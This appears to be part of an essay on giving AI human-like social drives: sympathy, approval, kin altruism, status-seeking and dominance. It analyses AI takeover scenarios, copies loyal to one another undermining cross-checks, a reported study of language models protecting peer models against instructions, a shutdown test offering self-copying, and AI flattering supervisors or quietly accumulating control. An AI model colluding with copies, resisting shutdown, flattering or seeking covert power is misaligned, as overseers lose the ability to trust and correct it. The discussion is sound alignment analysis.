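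### Caring about too few beings or too many

An AI with a perfect copy of Byrnes's circuit could still care about the wrong beings. *Social drives 1* lists five reasons why someone's suffering may not produce sympathy:

- You aren't thinking about them.
- You are thinking about them, but not as a person. For example, you may notice only their deformities, or see them as a kind of machine.
- You see them as an enemy.
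- They seem unimportant to you.
- You wrongly believe that they are fine.

Sympathy Reward can even encourage these mistakes. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to you, and helping is only one way to end that feeling. If someone's pain lowers an AI's reward by 5 units, helping would lower it by 3, and switching to another camera would lower it by 0.1, the AI gets the most reward by switching cameras.

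Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps looking. He suggests several reasons, including love, the pleasure people take in imagining how compassionate they seem to others, and anxiety, which holds their attention. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would have none of these reasons, and might have much more control than people do over what it sees.

The opposite mistake is to care about things that have no welfare, such as teddy bears. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes also speculates that, until roughly 1300 to 800 BC, people in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive, which might help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues.

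This could be a problem for Byrnes's own plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests developing an AI's sympathy by having it watch lots of YouTube. It would see only images of people there, so its sympathy might attach to images instead of people.

Byrnes would tune the AI's detectors to people and not to animals. He expects people would still want it to treat animals well, at least when this required no sacrifice. But animals would get only as much protection as people wanted to give them, which may be very little when protecting them requires a large sacrifice.

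### Pleasure that nobody asked for

Sympathy Reward depends on how people seem to feel, not on what they want. Byrnes therefore thinks a superintelligent AI with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with something that feels more pleasure than people do.

Byrnes thinks people feel a weak version of the same temptation. If there were a magical antidepressant, sympathy would give you some reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people wouldn't, and he thinks this is largely because Approval Reward leads them to take pride in respecting other people's wishes.

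Sympathy can go wrong in less dramatic ways too. People sometimes want others to have what they would enjoy themselves, so an AI that loved puzzles might give them to someone who is tired. A sympathetic AI might also relieve someone's distress now in a way that left them worse off later. If people learned that the AI responded to misery, they would have a reason to fake it.

Yoshida and Man's agents avoid part of the problem because their needs have set points. In the corridor, a possessor that fed its partner beyond the set point made its own drive worse. This removes the incentive to provide endless pleasure but not the incentive to control people, because a well-fed prisoner may be exactly at the set point for food.

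Engineers could also make Sympathy Reward weaker. Byrnes argues that a weak enough Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a strong enough one would override everything else, so some strength in between should make it important but not dominant. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

He also considers a slower route to the same outcome, in which an AI that wanted bliss but respected social norms might gradually change the norms until people accepted the heroin drips. He replies that an AI that took pride in respecting people might notice this pattern in its own behaviour and stop. This is plausible, but it requires the AI's pride to cover the effects of its actions over many years as well as how it treats people today.

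### Which social rewards to build in

Byrnes divides the rewards from the circuit into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their happiness | Approval Reward: you enjoy their good opinion of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy picking fights with them |

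In his 2026 essay, he recommends building versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AGI and leaving out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. He wants Sympathy Reward so that the AGI cares how people feel, and Approval Reward because he thinks it is the source of honesty, helpfulness and respect for other people's preferences. The simplest way to leave out the other two would be to make f always positive.

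Byrnes thinks an AGI without spite could still fight bullies by reasoning about how to protect their victims, whose suffering it would dislike. But if f is positive for everyone, the AGI will also enjoy the bully's pleasure. Suppose a victim's feelings are worth −5, the bully's +2 and those of ten amused onlookers +1 each. If the AGI paid equal attention to everyone and considered them equally important, the total would be +7, and sympathy alone would favour the bullying. To oppose the bullying, the AGI would also need a sense of fairness or respect for the victim's wishes.

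Leaving out spite could also make the AGI worse at understanding people. The predictor in Byrnes's circuit learns from the AGI's own feelings, so an AGI that had never felt spiteful might not recognise spite in others. Byrnes suggests that engineers could include a little spite, include it only during training, or find another way to label the emotions in the AGI's model of the world. He currently leans toward identifying those emotions by examining the AGI's internal workings. This might be possible, since researchers have found emotion vectors in language models, though a brain-like AGI might represent emotions differently.

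Byrnes sees no use in AI alignment for most other social drives, including play, lust and loneliness. He also leaves out love, because he thinks the engineering behind it is not interestingly different from that behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. But he gives love as one reason people don't look away from a friend who is suffering, so an AGI without it might look away from suffering more often. He would probably include a reward for paying attention to people, which would help, but the AGI could also get that reward by watching people who were already happy.

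## Kin altruism toward copies and descendants

Byrnes's circuit for compassion depends on who is a friend, but people also make sacrifices for relatives they don't particularly like. Biologists call this kin altruism. An AI's nearest equivalents to relatives would be its copies, the modified versions that come after it and perhaps the people who trained it.

### Hamilton's rule

An animal that helps another at its own expense should leave fewer offspring, so evolution seemingly ought to eliminate helpers. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton explained why it often doesn't. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives also helps copies of itself. Helping spreads when:

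r × b > c

Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of their genes inherited from the same ancestors. Suppose the helper loses 3 units and the recipient gains 10.

| Recipient | r | r × b | Does evolution favour helping at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | 2.5 | No |
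| Cousin | 0.125 | 1.25 | No |

A cousin would have to gain more than 24 units to justify the same sacrifice. For an exact copy, anything over 3 is enough.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots looked for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or split it among the other seven. Each robot had a small neural network with 33 adjustable connections, and robots that earned more were more likely to pass their settings on to the next generation. The researchers varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations.

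Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, though it varied widely between populations. This is strong support because the rule held even though the robots broke some of its assumptions, for example by having many mutations with large effects. But the researchers had designed the rewards so that costs and benefits simply added up, which they often don't in nature.

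These robots couldn't recognise their relatives, because they all looked alike, started in random places and had no memory. Sharing evolved because the robots nearby happened to be relatives. A robot from one of these groups would presumably have shared just as readily with strangers.

Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour evolution favours, and an animal can follow it without wanting to help its relatives or knowing who they are. An AI that inherited the human drive to help kin would inherit whatever cues the brain uses to recognise relatives, and those cues might lead it to treat the wrong individuals as kin.

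### How people recognise siblings

Nobody can see another person's genes, so the brain has to rely on cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that it keeps a "kinship index" for each familiar person. A higher index makes you more willing to help the person and more disgusted by the idea of sex with them. They tested two cues that might raise it:

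- seeing your mother care for the person as a newborn;
- living with the person while you are growing up.

Younger siblings can't use the first cue, because they weren't alive when their older siblings were born.

In one survey, 154 young people reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. When the first cue was absent, people who had lived with a sibling for longer helped that sibling more (a correlation of 0.41). When the cue was present, they helped a lot however long they had lived together (a correlation of 0.05). It took about 14 to 18 years of living together to match the effect of the first cue.

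The study used an indirect measure. The researchers assumed that participants had seen their mother care for a newborn sibling if they had lived with that sibling from birth and were certain they had the same mother.

The role of conscious belief is also unclear. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cues outweigh belief when the two conflict, because people helped older step- and adoptive siblings more if they had lived with them longer. That result comes from only 22 pairs. In a group of 162 pairs, beliefs about relatedness predicted helping better than years lived together did, though years together better predicted disgust at incest. A copy of the human drive might therefore respond partly to being told that someone is a relative.

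Later evidence supports the importance of living together. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues collected 330 questionnaires about full, half- and stepsiblings for *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020). Closer relatedness went with better relationships only among siblings who had not lived together as children. Only 21 of the questionnaires were about stepsiblings, so the study is better evidence about half-siblings than about stepsiblings, who share no parent.

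Lieberman and colleagues argue that children can't discover the cues to kinship by learning alone, whatever those cues are. To learn which cues predict relatedness, a child would already have to know who its relatives were. As with the symbol grounding problem, something innate has to start the learning.

### The cells behind parental care in mice

Parental care seems to use a separate mechanism, and researchers have found part of it in the mouse hypothalamus. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) studied cells that produce the signalling molecule galanin. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. When the researchers used light to activate the galanin cells, the males attacked in 2 of 18 trials, compared with 18 of 19 without the light, and they began grooming the pups.

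Destroying the cells had the opposite effect. Three weeks after mating, 75% of ordinary males cared for pups, but only 14% of males that had lost more than half of these cells did. Virgin females normally care for pups, but many attacked them after losing the cells.

A male mouse can care for his own young without recognising them. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), males become caring three weeks after mating, about when their pups would be born, and become dangerous to pups again about three weeks later, when pups normally stop nursing. This timing usually directs their care to their own offspring, but a stranger's pups could also benefit if they were nearby then.

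In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the cells receive signals from more than 20 brain areas and form separate groups with different jobs. Activating the connections of one group increased grooming. Activating those of another made mice climb over a barrier to reach pups more often, but males that had never mated still attacked the pups when they got there. An engineer who copied only the second group might build an AI that was eager to be near children but had no wish to look after them.

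### What the cues would do in a mind that can be copied

Suppose engineers raise an AI for several years in a simulated home with a human caregiver and another AI of a different design. They then make two copies of it. Both copies remember the caregiver and the other AI but have never met each other.

If copies of an AI inherit the human tendency to treat those they grew up with as kin, each copy will treat another AI it grew up with as a sibling and its own duplicate as a stranger. Under Hamilton's rule, it should favor the duplicate, because the copies have a relatedness of 1 to each other and perhaps 0 to the other AI. Similarly, every copy of an emulated woman would love her brother but would lack this cue of kinship with the other copies, because they didn't grow up together.

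The copies might become attached later. If the cue counted time as the copies experienced it, copies running 100 times as fast as a person could spend 14 years together in about 51 days. Copies that exist for only an afternoon would not reach 14 years. An AI that learned from a large collection of text without living with anyone would start with no siblings.

The kinship cue of seeing one's mother with a newborn is harder to translate to an AI. If the AI treated the engineers who started it up as its mother, it might accept every later model they built as a younger sibling, even models with completely different goals. The cue would not lead it to treat a copy of itself started up by another company as kin.

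Parental care would need a new trigger too. Engineers could turn it on whenever the AI made a copy, but the copy would be as capable as its parent from the start. The mouse's three-week limit would make no sense for a copy either.

Lieberman and colleagues also list physical resemblance as a possible cue to kinship. Resemblance would work well for copies, which would initially write, speak and reason identically. But any other AI could learn to imitate them to get help.

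Engineers could avoid cues by having the AI compare its own code with another system's, which no animal can do. But they would still have to decide what to measure. Further training can slightly change almost every number in a neural network, so a test for identical numbers might classify a copy as unrelated after a single round of training. A test for similar behaviour would again be vulnerable to imitation.

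### Dropping the drive or directing it at someone

Byrnes's default AI would have no kin altruism. Its copies might still cooperate very well if they all wanted the same result, such as better solar cells, but they would become rivals if each wanted something for itself, such as control of the laboratory.

Kin altruism that attached to copies would make them loyal to each other even when their goals differed. This could be useful to an AI's owner and dangerous to everyone else, since developers might ask one copy to check another's work. Copying also removes the limit on how many relatives an AI can have, whereas a human parent can have only so many children. Suppose an AI values a unit of benefit to a copy at 0.5 and the same benefit to a person at 0.1. If it took 1,000 units from a person and gave 1 unit to each of 1,000 copies, it would value the gain at 500 and the loss at only 100.

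If kin altruism attached to whoever raised the AI, at least some humans would benefit. But every copy made after the AI's upbringing would inherit the same attachments. A company could have a million AI workers who were all devoted to the same three engineers and would take their side against the company, the customers or the public. An AI raised by a large, varied group would be safer in this respect, though its attachment to each person might be weak.

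Attachment to the people who raised the AI therefore looks better for humans than attachment to copies, but only if someone chooses those people carefully. Neither would make the AI care about people in general. (Loyalty to unrelated members of a group is a separate drive.)

### Clans, twins and superorganisms

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects copies of the same person to form clans whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

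Identical twins are the nearest human comparison to copies. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. This somewhat supports Hanson's prediction. But fraternal twins also grow up together and have the same mother, so the two cues that Lieberman and colleagues studied can't easily explain the difference. Identical twins may respond to their resemblance or to knowing that they are identical. They may also predict each other more easily because they think alike.

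If twins cooperate because they can predict each other, copies of an AI could cooperate without any kin drive, because each could expect the other to make the same choice. This effect would probably weaken as the copies had different experiences. If twins cooperate because of a lifetime of closeness, their behavior is weak evidence of how copies that have just met would behave.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a seminar the same year, he compared such groups to social insects.

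Suppose a copy can volunteer for deletion, and the computing power this frees lets its group repair a fault and run two more copies. In Hamilton's rule, the loss (c) is 1 and the gain (b) is 2. The copies' relatedness (r) is 1, so r × b is greater than c and evolution favours the sacrifice. If they were only as related as full siblings, r would be 0.5, r × b would equal c, and the sacrifice would bring no advantage.

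People rarely had exact copies in our evolutionary past, so emulations would probably start out much less willing to make such sacrifices. Selection could change this quickly. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala explain in their summary of Shulman's paper that emulations are easy to duplicate, which makes it easy to preserve individuals with useful traits. Employers would find it useful for an emulation not to mind being deleted.

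Shulman thinks coordination within such groups could make them more likely to override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for Yudkowsky's case that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson instead expects many competing clans.

Shulman's argument is convincing if owners can copy whichever minds they like and the most successful groups grow. It is much weaker if laws limit copying or if emulations can refuse to be copied. The argument also doesn't require an AI to inherit the human kin drive. The simulated robots started with random behaviour, and selection was enough to make them share. A company that wanted copies of a brain-like AI to sacrifice themselves could skip selection and write that willingness into the reward function.

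### Language models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight language models tested acted to protect another model, although nobody had told them to and doing so conflicted with their instructions. They protected even models they recognised as uncooperative, but were more protective of cooperative ones, with protection rates reaching 99% in some cases. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another model was present.

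The researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) suggest the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models might also be imitating people, who protect their families and sometimes strangers.

The results are good evidence of protective behaviour, but they don't show that the models have a drive to help their kin. The stronger protection of cooperative models looks more like loyalty to a good colleague. To test for kin altruism, researchers could describe the same history of cooperation each time and vary only whether the other model was a copy of the one being tested. A model with a kin drive should protect the copy more, but so might a model that was imitating human writing, if it had been trained on stories about brothers.

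### Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, wants to give AI the parental form of kin altruism. He proposed this in a keynote at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Shibu (2025), *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'*. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks people won't be able to keep a more intelligent AI permanently subservient. He points to a baby's control over its mother as the only case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

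Hinton also expects the instinct to last. In a column about the speech, Palmer quotes him as saying that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die". By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness. The argument is sound for an AI that already cares about people and understands what the change would do, but it doesn't help developers create the first such AI.

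BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he promoted the idea again in a later talk, arguing that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. According to one of his slides, such an AI would want people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he returned to the subject in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026. It also quotes him contrasting an assistant, whom you can fire, with a mother, whom you can't.

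The most immediate objection is that nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct. The mouse research has located important cells but hasn't explained everything they respond to, and people may differ from mice. Even a perfect copy of a mother's circuits would respond to babies, while most of the people the AI met would be adults. Hinton suggests training AI to develop the instinct. Training on human examples could produce a motherly manner fairly easily, but as with other imitated drives, it might not survive further training.

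Mothers also usually put their own children ahead of other people's, and Gyuris and colleagues cite evidence that parents tend to invest more in their older, healthier children. An AI mother might similarly favour its own users, or the people it expected to do best. Hinton's proposal needs something closer to equal concern for everyone, which evolution did not produce in mothers.

Parents also control their children, often for good reasons. A baby's cries can get it fed at three in the morning, but the baby doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. Hinton's example shows that a weaker being can get a stronger one to look after it, which is a much more limited kind of control. An AI mother that disapproved of motorcycles might help an adult live a long time but never let them ride one. If people couldn't fire the AI, they couldn't correct it when it was wrong about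 what was good for them.

Finally, if an AI designed a better version of itself, the new version would depend on it at first and resemble it far more than any human does. If the AI's maternal instinct attached to the new version, people would have to compete with it for the AI's care.

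## Status-seeking and dominance

People care a great deal about what others think of them and want some kind of status, although most parents look after a baby regardless of what it thinks of them. An AI that copied only part of the brain could inherit the human wish to be admired, the wish to be feared, both, or neither.

### Two routes to influence

Psychologists distinguish two forms of status. Prestige is deference that people freely give to someone they admire, such as a skilled hunter. Dominance is deference that someone wins through fear, though not necessarily fear of violence. Kevin Simler's *Social Status*, published on Melting Asphalt, gives the example of bosses who threaten to fire employees or shame them in public.

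Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes work within the same group. They put 191 students who didn't know each other into 36 single-sex groups of four to six. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and a high score would earn every member $5.

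Afterwards, the students rated how much they admired and feared each of the others. The researchers measured how far each student had shaped the group's decision, and outside observers also rated each student's influence. Three theories made different predictions:

| Theory | Do admired people have more influence? | Do feared people have more influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups defer to competence | Yes | No |
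| Rank comes from winning conflicts | No | Yes |
| Prestige and dominance are separate routes | Yes | Yes |

The results supported dominance and prestige as separate routes to status. *Two ways to the top* (2013), Cheng's thesis, also reports that dominant people lowered the pitch of their voices in the first few minutes, while prestige had no consistent connection with changes in pitch. In earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite, the correlation between a person's dominance and prestige was only 0.03 to 0.12, so how much people feared someone hardly predicted whether they also admired them.

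The students in the experiment were strangers who spent 20 minutes discussing an imaginary crash, so they had little reason to fear each other. They also gave their ratings after the task, and by then some may have come to admire or fear whoever had just got their way. Warren (2019), in *Testing an Evo Psych theory outside of the lab*, reports that both kinds of hierarchy also appear in Cornish choirs and chess clubs, which makes it less likely that the result depends on an artificial task.

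Cheng and colleagues distinguish both forms of status from power, which is control over rewards and punishments. An AI that ran a company's payroll would have power even if nobody admired or feared it.

### Why genes can't specify a desire for status

Byrnes argues that no gene could directly specify a desire for status, because status is too abstract. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. If he had said Fang instead, you might have felt very differently, even though your brain would have handled much the same kinds of sounds and memories. Your genes can't connect either idea directly to a reward because of the symbol grounding problem.

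Genes can connect cruder signals to behaviour. For example, the mouse circuit that tallies won fights could help a frequent winner rise in rank, but it only has to register wins. A mouse that kept beating weak opponents might become more aggressive without rising in rank.

Byrnes traces people's desire for prestige to Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked, which comes from the same proposed circuit as compassion. Someone with this reward can seek status without having any concept of status. For example, a man who wants to be a film star may not connect his ambition with a teenager's wish to sit at the popular table.

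People want approval from some people much more than from others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he now thinks this depends on how important the encounter feels, as long as the other person isn't an enemy. He used to think it depended on how much you admire the other person. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but barely cared about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him.

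Byrnes thinks the feeling that someone is important is partly innate. For example, tall people may command attention because they could win a fight. An AI that met people only through text would need another way to judge importance. If its engineers used people's online follower counts, the AI might crave the approval of celebrities and ignore its supervisors.

### What Approval Reward produces

In *Social drives 2*, his 2025 essay on Approval Reward, Byrnes uses it to explain several kinds of behaviour:

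- People seek credit and avoid blame. This can make them helpful, but it can also make them flatter their bosses and pretend not to notice problems.
- They seek prestige, because it is pleasant to be with people who like and admire them.
- They follow the norms of people who matter to them. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.
- They feel pride. Imagining a friend's approval produces a faint version of the reward, and Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day.

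Byrnes thinks pride also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose you like both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, you will probably think of walking as what you really want and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. He thinks this happens because you tend to imagine how you look to other people when you think about yourself, so the thought of wanting something feels good when they would approve. People then use willpower to support the desires that feel like their own.

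A commenter on the essay objects that Approval Reward can't explain why people began punishing those who break norms. Unless your friends already know that people punish what they dislike, punishing a liar won't show them that you value honesty.

Byrnes replies with a story about two sisters whose parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat her as an enemy, and Alice gets angry. From cases like this, everyone learns that people get angry at those whose actions they dislike. Someone can then impress a friend who loves honesty by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how Beth comes to seem like an enemy.

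His answer creates a problem for the simplest design he suggests for leaving out spite, an AI that never sees anyone as an enemy. Such an AI could learn to punish liars from people who already do, but a society of such AIs might never start punishing them.

Other researchers also give approval a large role in spreading norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people have used approval to reward behaviour and disapproval to punish it since early in human history. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes challenges the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution.

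Byrnes's theory doesn't require such mechanisms either, since Approval Reward responds to people's feelings and not to rules. If he is right, engineers could build an AI that follows norms without programming any into it, but which norms it followed would depend on whose approval it wanted.

### The drive to feel feared

Byrnes thinks dominance comes from a separate circuit, which makes it rewarding when someone seems afraid of you or submits to you. We can write a simplified version as:

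r = c × a × q

Here c (whether you are thinking of another person) and a (how important the encounter feels) have the same meanings as in the compassion formula, and q is how frightened or submissive the person seems. Like Approval Reward, the circuit would respond most strongly during eye contact, so it would mainly reward you when you are the one being feared.

This formula sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a bully threatens you and your friend, and your friend cowers, q is high and the formula predicts that you would enjoy it. Byrnes suggests that the circuit might switch off when you are also afraid. But that wouldn't help if the bully threatened only your friend and you felt safe.

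An evolutionary explanation is easy to find, because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without having to fight. There is less direct evidence for the circuit. Byrnes infers it partly from the way rodents submit, for example by rolling onto their backs, and counts it among his more speculative proposals. We would expect the low correlation between prestige and dominance if they came from separate drives, but we might also see it if a single drive for status led people to use whatever they were good at, whether impressing people or frightening them.

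In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes says the drive to feel feared is much stronger in some people than in others. If this drive has its own circuit, engineers could copy Approval Reward without it. The AI would then want to be admired but would get no pleasure from frightening anyone. It might still make threats if they helped it achieve something else.

### Hanson and Simler on hidden motives

Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler think status explains much of human behaviour. In their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, they argue that people often hide selfish motives, including the desire for status, even from themselves. Some writers go further and treat most human behaviour as an attempt to gain prestige. On this view, someone who sincerely denies seeking status may be wrong, because people gain status more easily when they don't realise they are seeking it.

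Hanson and Simler cite laughter as evidence of self-deception. People generally don't know why they laugh, though they know why they flinch, which is also involuntary. Hanson and Simler think this ignorance needs a special explanation. Byrnes replies that the purpose of laughter is simply harder to work out than the purpose of flinching.

He also doubts that genes could make people ignorant of one particular thing. He compares this to asking a programmer to change an image classifier's training code so that the classifier is confused only about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres. The code contains general rules for learning from pictures, so the programmer would have nowhere to make the change.

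This is a good argument against the existence of an innate instinct for self-deception if the cortex learns from scratch. But Byrnes accepts that people engage in ordinary wishful thinking, which could also hide a desire for status.

The two sides also disagree about what people find rewarding. Suppose you bring Zoe good news. If prestige explains everything, you enjoy telling her because she will admire you more in future. Byrnes thinks you enjoy her pleasure at that moment, and any later admiration is a bonus. He calls this a minor dispute, because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

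They differ more when someone defends a principle and expects everyone to despise them for it. Byrnes attributes this behavior to pride, which can depend on an imaginary audience. Some people care what a cartoon character would think of them, though the character can't raise their status. A proponent of the status theory could reply that the person defending the principle hopes to impress somebody eventually. But if a hidden hope of status can explain any sacrifice, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

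The dispute could matter more for an AI. An AI that wanted future prestige would have more reason to gather power and to control what people learned about it than one that only enjoyed doing things people would approve of.

### The designer's dilemma

Byrnes thinks much of human honesty comes from pride, so leaving out Approval Reward could remove pride in honesty along with vanity. The AI might then tell the truth only when doing so was useful to it. But an AI with Approval Reward could learn to look good instead of being good.

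Suppose a supervisor asks an AI whether her plan will work, and it won't. If the AI says so, her disappointment costs it 2 units of reward. If it praises the plan, her pleasure is worth 3 units, but there is a probability p that she will discover the lie, which would cost it 10. The expected rewards are:

honest answer = −2

flattering answer = 3 − 10p

Approval alone favours honesty only if p is above 50%. If pride in honesty is worth another 3 units, the honest answer earns 1, and the AI should be honest whenever p is above 20%. Pride helps, but the AI would still flatter her if it thought she was very unlikely to find out. (Whether approval could restrain an AI much more powerful than the people around it is a further question.)

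Byrnes also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The supervisor reacts immediately to how an answer comes across, so the AI gets plenty of practice at predicting that reaction. It may get little or no feedback about lies she never discovers.

An AI could also change whose approval it gets. According to Byrnes, powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers partly because they choose pleasant company and partly because their subordinates badly want to please them. An AI with millions of users could give most of its attention to those who praised it. If it became famous enough, even users who disagreed with it might start telling it what it wanted to hear.

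### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the person-first route, Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities all admire people who know about wine. He learns about it to win their approval and becomes proud of what he knows.

On the desire-first route, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. He finds other enthusiasts exciting and comes to admire them. Since they would approve of his interest in wine, Approval Reward makes him proud of it.

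Byrnes suspects that people also react partly as if others shared their enthusiasms. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care, and leaves, but the boy beams with joy.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for AI. On the person-first route, engineers could make an AI want the approval of a particular person, say Hugh. But Hugh might approve of honest work on some days and flattery on others. Every rewarded case would involve his approval, but only some would involve honesty, so the AI would probably learn to seek his approval by any means that worked.

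To follow the desire-first route, engineers could give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might then admire clear thinkers and take pride in being clear and honest with people. Any capable AI will try to avoid confusion, because confusion gets in the way of its goals, but Byrnes hopes this pride would make the AI want to share the truth as well as know it.

The plan relies on several steps that may not work. For example, con artists can hate being confused and still enjoy confusing others. Byrnes also bases the idea partly on introspection, because it is how he explains his own scrupulous honesty. He says he would never have proposed something so convoluted without the human example.

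Whether an AI would keep this kind of pride depends on why the eight-year-old was so happy. If he wrongly believed that the adult was enjoying the game, a more intelligent AI would correct the mistake and might lose the pride that depended on it. Byrnes now leans towards an explanation that doesn't require a false belief, in which thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other, but he is still quite uncertain about it.

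A reader of the proposal raises a more basic doubt. A truth-seeking person could argue about endless things, and the reader suspects that people choose among them by unconsciously calculating how their status would be affected. If so, an AI that copied this kind of personality might also need the desire for status, or some other way to choose which truths were worth pursuing.

### Power without a drive to dominate

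In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They say AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. They compare intelligence to horns, which don't by themselves make an animal want to dominate.

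This is a good argument about innate drives. An AI that copied only the cortex's way of learning would have no reason to enjoy people's fear. But the argument doesn't cover an AI whose engineers copied the evolved drive to feel feared from a human brain, or one that learned to act from the writings of ambitious people.

Elliot Olds, a commenter in the online debate that followed, replied by pointing to instrumental convergence. An AI that wanted only to design solar cells could seek control of a laboratory without wanting to dominate the people who worked there.

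Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument about survival. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test about which he said that AIs "want to survive like we do". Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had abandoned this goal and would shut the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

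The test is weak evidence that chatbots want to survive for their own sake, because the researchers supplied both an overriding goal and a way to escape.

*The Selfish Machine* questions Zador and LeCun's assumption that AI will escape natural selection. If companies continue to copy whichever systems keep the most users and computing power, systems that compete for these resources could become more common, even if nobody built in a drive to compete.

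An AI that sought power only as a means to other goals might behave very differently from a human tyrant who enjoys being feared and needs people to know who is in charge. If the AI only wanted to keep its laboratory, it might prefer that nobody noticed how much it controlled, so its politeness would offer little reassurance.

Researchers could look for these motives by giving a group of AI agents a shared task and a public leaderboard. In some trials, top-ranked agents would get more computing power. In others, the agents would know that their rank affected nothing and that nobody would look at it. An agent that sought power as a means to other goals should compete in the first case and ignore the leaderboard in the second. If the other agents could see the ranking and seemed impressed by it, an agent with Approval Reward might compete even when winning brought no computing power. An agent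 with a drive to feel feared might threaten others that had already agreed to cooperate.

Agents trained on human writing would be harder to interpret, since they might compete simply because people usually do. Researchers could train these agents on tasks where chasing rank lowers their reward, then test whether they still chase rank on new tasks.

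## In-group bias and hostility to outsiders

People compete for status within their groups, but they also take sides between groups. A woman who buys lunch for her own office and ignores the office next door favours her group. If she would pay to spoil the other office's lunch, she is hostile to outsiders. A simple formula separates the two motives:

U = m + w × x + v × y

Here m is what she keeps, x is what a member of her group gets, and y is what an outsider gets. The weights w and v are how much she cares about the group member's share and the outsider's share. If v is at least zero but smaller than w, she favours her group without wishing anyone harm. If v is negative, she wants outsiders to lose. An AI with the first motive might neglect outsiders when resources were scarce, while an AI with the second would spend resources to hurt them.

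### Minimal groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate. He and his collaborators looked for bias between groups that had no real conflict over resources (Otten, 2016).

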